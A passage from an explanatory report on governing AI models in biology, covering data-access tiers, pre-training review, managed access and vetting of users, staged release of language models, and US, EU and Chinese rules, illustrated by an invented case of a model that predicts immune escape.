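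The restrictions would apply only to new data. They also rest on the assumption that a model needs measurements of what viruses do, not just their genetic sequences, to gain the most dangerous abilities. The researchers acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive. If such models become good enough, the strictest tiers will protect data that an attacker does not need.

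If the assumption holds, though, restricting data could allow more openness elsewhere. Developers could worry less about publishing a model's weights if the data needed to retrain it for harm were hard to get.

### Reviewing a model before training

Hanke and colleagues want scientists to weigh a model's risks and benefits before they build it. Developers would face a review if they can reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous ability or if they plan to train it on data from BDL-1 or above.

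This suits biological models better than chatbots. A chatbot may end up with dangerous knowledge that nobody intended it to have, but scientists usually know what a biological model is for when they apply for funding. For example, scientists built the EVEscape model to predict viral mutations that evade immunity.

At a university, the lead scientist would flag the project and a review board would help assess it. Funders would look for projects the scientist had missed, and a company would use its own ethics board. The reviewers could ask the developers to leave out some data, restrict access to the finished model or, as a last resort, not build it. Hanke and colleagues expect reviews to affect only a small fraction of models. They would keep the process voluntary until it proved workable, then make it compulsory for models that could contribute to a pandemic.

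The process fails if nobody flags the project. Experts also disagree about what one can "reasonably expect" of an experiment, and a model that has not been built is even harder to judge. Nobody has yet worked out numerical scores or a threshold for refusal.

### Deciding who may use a finished model

NTI's managed-access framework, published in January 2026, sorts biological models into four levels of risk based on how far someone could misuse their abilities. A model's level rises if its developers used new laboratory data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms.

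| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

An institutional email address might be enough to show that a user is identifiable and legitimate. To show a reason for access, the user might also have a video call with the host and point to published papers. To verify a specific project, the host would check grant documents or ask a colleague who knows the plans.

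Hosted access has less strict conditions because the host can monitor for unusual use. The framework is stricter about downloads than current practice. NTI's description of level 2 includes, as an example, a broad genomic model that has not been validated in a laboratory, so even that model's weights would not be available to everyone.

Managed access costs money for as long as the model is in use. NTI's interviewees mentioned computing, legal fees and staff to check applicants, which a university laboratory with high turnover may struggle to sustain. An approved user could also copy the model and pass it on, even if the licence forbids it.

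Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know your scientist*, would leave much of the checking to research institutions. Their plan borrows from the rules that make banks identify customers and watch for money laundering. A scientist would apply through a university or company, which would confirm the scientist's identity and vouch for the project. The model's host would decide which institutions to trust, screen the model's outputs and look for behaviour that did not fit the stated purpose. A reviewer would probably let someone working on flu vaccines continue after generating sequences resembling viral proteins, but would look more closely if the same sequences came from someone who claimed to study mitochondria (the parts of cells that produce energy).

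Hosts would also share lists of people and institutions that had broken the rules, so that someone banned from one service could not simply move to another. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their plan does not work for open models, that a state could set up a front institution, and that an insider could misuse genuine credentials. These gaps look serious because the users in Anthropic's September 2026 cases were working scientists, and an institution that supports such research would presumably vouch for the people doing it.

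### Releasing language models in stages

Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights after a fixed period of hosted access. Özcan and colleagues propose release stages that depend on test results instead of time. Government AI institutes would work with specialists in fields such as biosecurity to set danger thresholds, and developers could still publish the weights of models below them.

If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer would let only vetted researchers download it, much as UK Biobank does with health data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", an isolated system that does not give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

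The obstacle is the lack of agreed thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic took extra precautions with Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people make weapons. That same month DeepSeek published an updated version of its open-weight model R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure danger, so R1 may have been the safer of the two in biology, but no common test existed to compare them. Licences are a poor substitute for control of the weights. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but people in China allegedly used them for that anyway.

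### An invented case: predicting immune escape

Suppose a university group wants to build a model that predicts which mutations would let a family of respiratory viruses escape people's immunity. The model could help a vaccine maker prepare for the next variant or help an attacker choose one. The group plans to train it on public genetic sequences and new measurements from a partner laboratory, then publish everything.

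The project meets both triggers that Hanke and colleagues propose. The model's sole purpose is to predict immune escape, an ability that experts have ranked among the most concerning. Its training data also falls within the restricted levels. The lead scientist should therefore ask for a review before applying for a grant.

The plan raises the risk because the model's ability could cause severe harm and open weights would let anyone use it unobserved. Other people also could not easily build an equal model from public data, since only this group has the new measurements. The risk is somewhat lower because the model covers a single family of viruses. The reviewers would also ask whether it is likely to outperform existing open models, because publishing it would add little danger if it is not.

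The group also has to name a public-health use, say how soon it could happen, and explain why a safer approach would not work. Suppose a vaccine maker has agreed to use the predictions within a year. The reviewers might ask whether the company needs predictions about every possible mutation, or only about variants that doctors have already found in patients. A narrower model could offer much of the benefit with less risk.

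The reviewers have to use their judgement, because no formula combines these considerations. Suppose they approve the project on condition that the group restricts both the data and the model.

The new measurements would be at least BDL-3, because they concern immune escape in human viruses. They would be BDL-4 if this family could cause a pandemic and the data covered variants that escape immunity better than known natural strains. In both cases the group would train the model inside a trusted research environment, and the public sequences would stay public.

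The finished model would probably be at level 4 under NTI's criteria, because it combines the genomes of dangerous viruses with new laboratory results. NTI would let an approved user with a specific project download the model if they promised not to share it, but *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* would not let the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data leave the secure environment. The stricter rule seems better in this case, because a leak could not be undone and the vaccine maker can do its work with a hosted version.

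The group could still publish its code and overall results. NTI accepts that code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge a new technique. Without the new measurements, those scientists could not use the code to reproduce the full model. The group and its reviewers could also agree before training that certain test results, such as good predictions for viruses absent from the training data, would lead to tighter access.

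### Where outsiders could take part

Outsiders could have the most influence at the first review, when the group can still change or drop the project. Members of the public could sit on the review board under a confidentiality agreement. They could judge whether a faster vaccine is worth the risk, and whether it would reach people like them, knowing only the model's purpose, the general kind of harm it might enable and how confident the experts are.

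People outside the project could also comment on the general rules for classifying data and approving users. Consulting them on these rules would be safer than consulting them on each application, which might contain sensitive details. Once the model was in use, an independent auditor could inspect the host's logs and publish how many applicants the host had accepted, refused and suspended, and why.

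Hanke and colleagues suggest an anonymised registry of review decisions, mainly so that reviewers can learn from each other. If the registry were also public, anyone could see whether a review board had ever said no. The entry for this case could state the data level, the form of release, the main reasons and any conflicts of interest. It should leave out the measurements, the model's specific predictions and details of any test that exposed a weakness in a safeguard. A thief might learn from even a vague entry that a valuable model exists, but the group's own publications would probably reveal that anyway.

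### Delay and unequal access

Scientists have good reason to fear that reviews will be slow. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health control access to human genetic data and can take months to answer a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. In 2025, the American government paused 40 projects over concerns about dangerous changes to pathogens. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. They were still on hold in September 2026.

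Those projects involved laboratory work under broad rules, while the new proposals would have narrow triggers, deadlines and appeals. These would help, but a deadline is useful only if there are enough reviewers to meet it. Hanke and colleagues admit that very few people understand AI, biosecurity and national security together. An overloaded board would have to decide either late or carelessly. Reviewing only the few most dangerous kinds of model at first would make overload less likely.

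Checks on legitimacy also tend to favour people at rich, well-known institutions. NTI's interviewees worried most about scientists in poorer countries and at new organisations, some of whom depend on open tools. Feldman and colleagues suggest that an established institution could sponsor a small company or an independent researcher, but the outsider would then depend on the sponsor's goodwill. They leave appeals and time limits to each host, so a scientist whose university has a poor reputation might be refused with no way to appeal.

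NTI replies that a hosted model can be easier to use than an open one because the user doesn't need powerful computers or much technical skill. That is a strong argument if access is cheap and the host judges unusual applicants individually. But ease of use does not help scientists who distrust the host. One interviewee said that some might not want to identify themselves, in case their research interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Foreign scientists might also be reluctant to use a platform run by the American government.

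Scientists who restrict access to a model may also find it harder to publish, because most journals require authors to make data and tools openly available. Several of the people NTI interviewed had negotiated exceptions. Journals could make publishing easier by accepting managed access as a standard way to meet this requirement.

### Gatekeepers with interests of their own

A scientist who asks for a review invites extra work and may put a grant at risk. The university wants the grant too, and a company's ethics board may not want to delay a product. A commercial host that chose which institutions to trust could use that power against a competitor.

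The proposed Pathogen Data Board would be separate from the NIH because the NIH funds much of the research it would otherwise be regulating. Hanke and colleagues also recommend at least two independent reviewers for each case. These measures address bias in the review, but they cannot help if a scientist never asks for one. Having funders check every relevant grant application would be more reliable than leaving applicants to request a review, although it would miss models that need no grant.

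### Public data and developers abroad

Much of the relevant data is already on the internet, and anyone can use it to retrain an open model. Jassi Pannu, who helped to develop the data levels, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that legitimate researchers should have access, "but we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet". Pannu's argument is about future data. Detailed measurements of how viruses behave are expensive to produce, so the datasets most useful to an attacker may not exist yet. That is plausible, but researchers still need to test how much these measurements add to what a model learns from public sequences.

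The exception for outbreaks creates a similar problem. Scientists would rightly share data on a new pandemic virus at once, but nobody could make it private again when the emergency ended. Over time, the viruses that have proved most dangerous might have the most public data.

Developers in other countries could ignore the rules. Strict reviews might also push projects towards places with little oversight, which could increase the total risk. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* concedes that its system will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts something similar. It cites the international agreement to share Human Genome Project data as a reason for hope. An agreement to withhold data is harder to keep, though, because a single country can defeat it by releasing the data.

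A better reason for hope is that the data is expensive to produce. Many people can fine-tune a model, but far fewer laboratories can produce large sets of measurements on dangerous viruses. An agreement among the countries that host those laboratories would therefore cover most new data, even if AI developers elsewhere did not join.

### American rules on biological research

The United States has no broad federal law on AI in biology. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research (experiments that make a pathogen more harmful in specified ways) and to replace the existing rules on risky research. The U.S. Government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026.

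The policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even if scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The 2024 policy it replaced recommended voluntary review of computer models that could directly help someone design an enhanced pathogen. The new policy instead sets up a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology.

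The university group in the invented case could therefore build its model with federal money and publish the weights. The rules would apply if the group then planned to make one of the predicted viruses. The list of prohibited outcomes includes weakening the protection people get from immunity or vaccines, so the government would probably refuse to fund that part. The partner laboratory's measurements might also need a review, depending on its methods.

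The policy sets up a review for laboratory work that might cross its risk threshold, similar to the review Hanke and colleagues want for models. The institution's review body, with at least five experts, assesses the risks and benefits. A single national board then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents on their review bodies, and it requires the national board to name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations. The government could extend this system to the riskiest computer models instead of designing a new system.

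It would first have to make the rules clearer. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the bans would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The bans apply only to federally funded research, though the government is considering rules for private research.

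On 5 November 2026 the White House added a policy requiring scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that Congress would have to act to cover buyers without federal funding. Still, the policy may do more to reduce the risk from open biological models than any rule on AI, because it applies no matter how a scientist designed the DNA.

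### American rules on frontier models

Separate arrangements cover the most capable general models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

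Early access would let officials test an open-weight model while its developer could still change its plans. The withdrawal worked only because Anthropic hosted the models. The arrangement gives outsiders little say. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

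State laws require more openness about decisions. California already makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, and New York will require the same of those with more than $500 million in annual revenue from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). None of these arrangements is likely to apply to a university that publishes a specialised biological model.

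### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

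A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how companies can comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues note that it puts more weight on safeguards and documentation before an open model's release, because monitoring the model afterwards is hard. A large open-weight language model that can help with biology could fall under the Act. Most specialised biological models would not, because they do a narrow range of tasks, need far less computing power or serve only scientific research.

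China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of a model through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

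The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse, but the draft would not affect existing open biological models. It could affect a new one only if that model used a listed technology, and even then the simpler licensing for open-source exports might still permit it.
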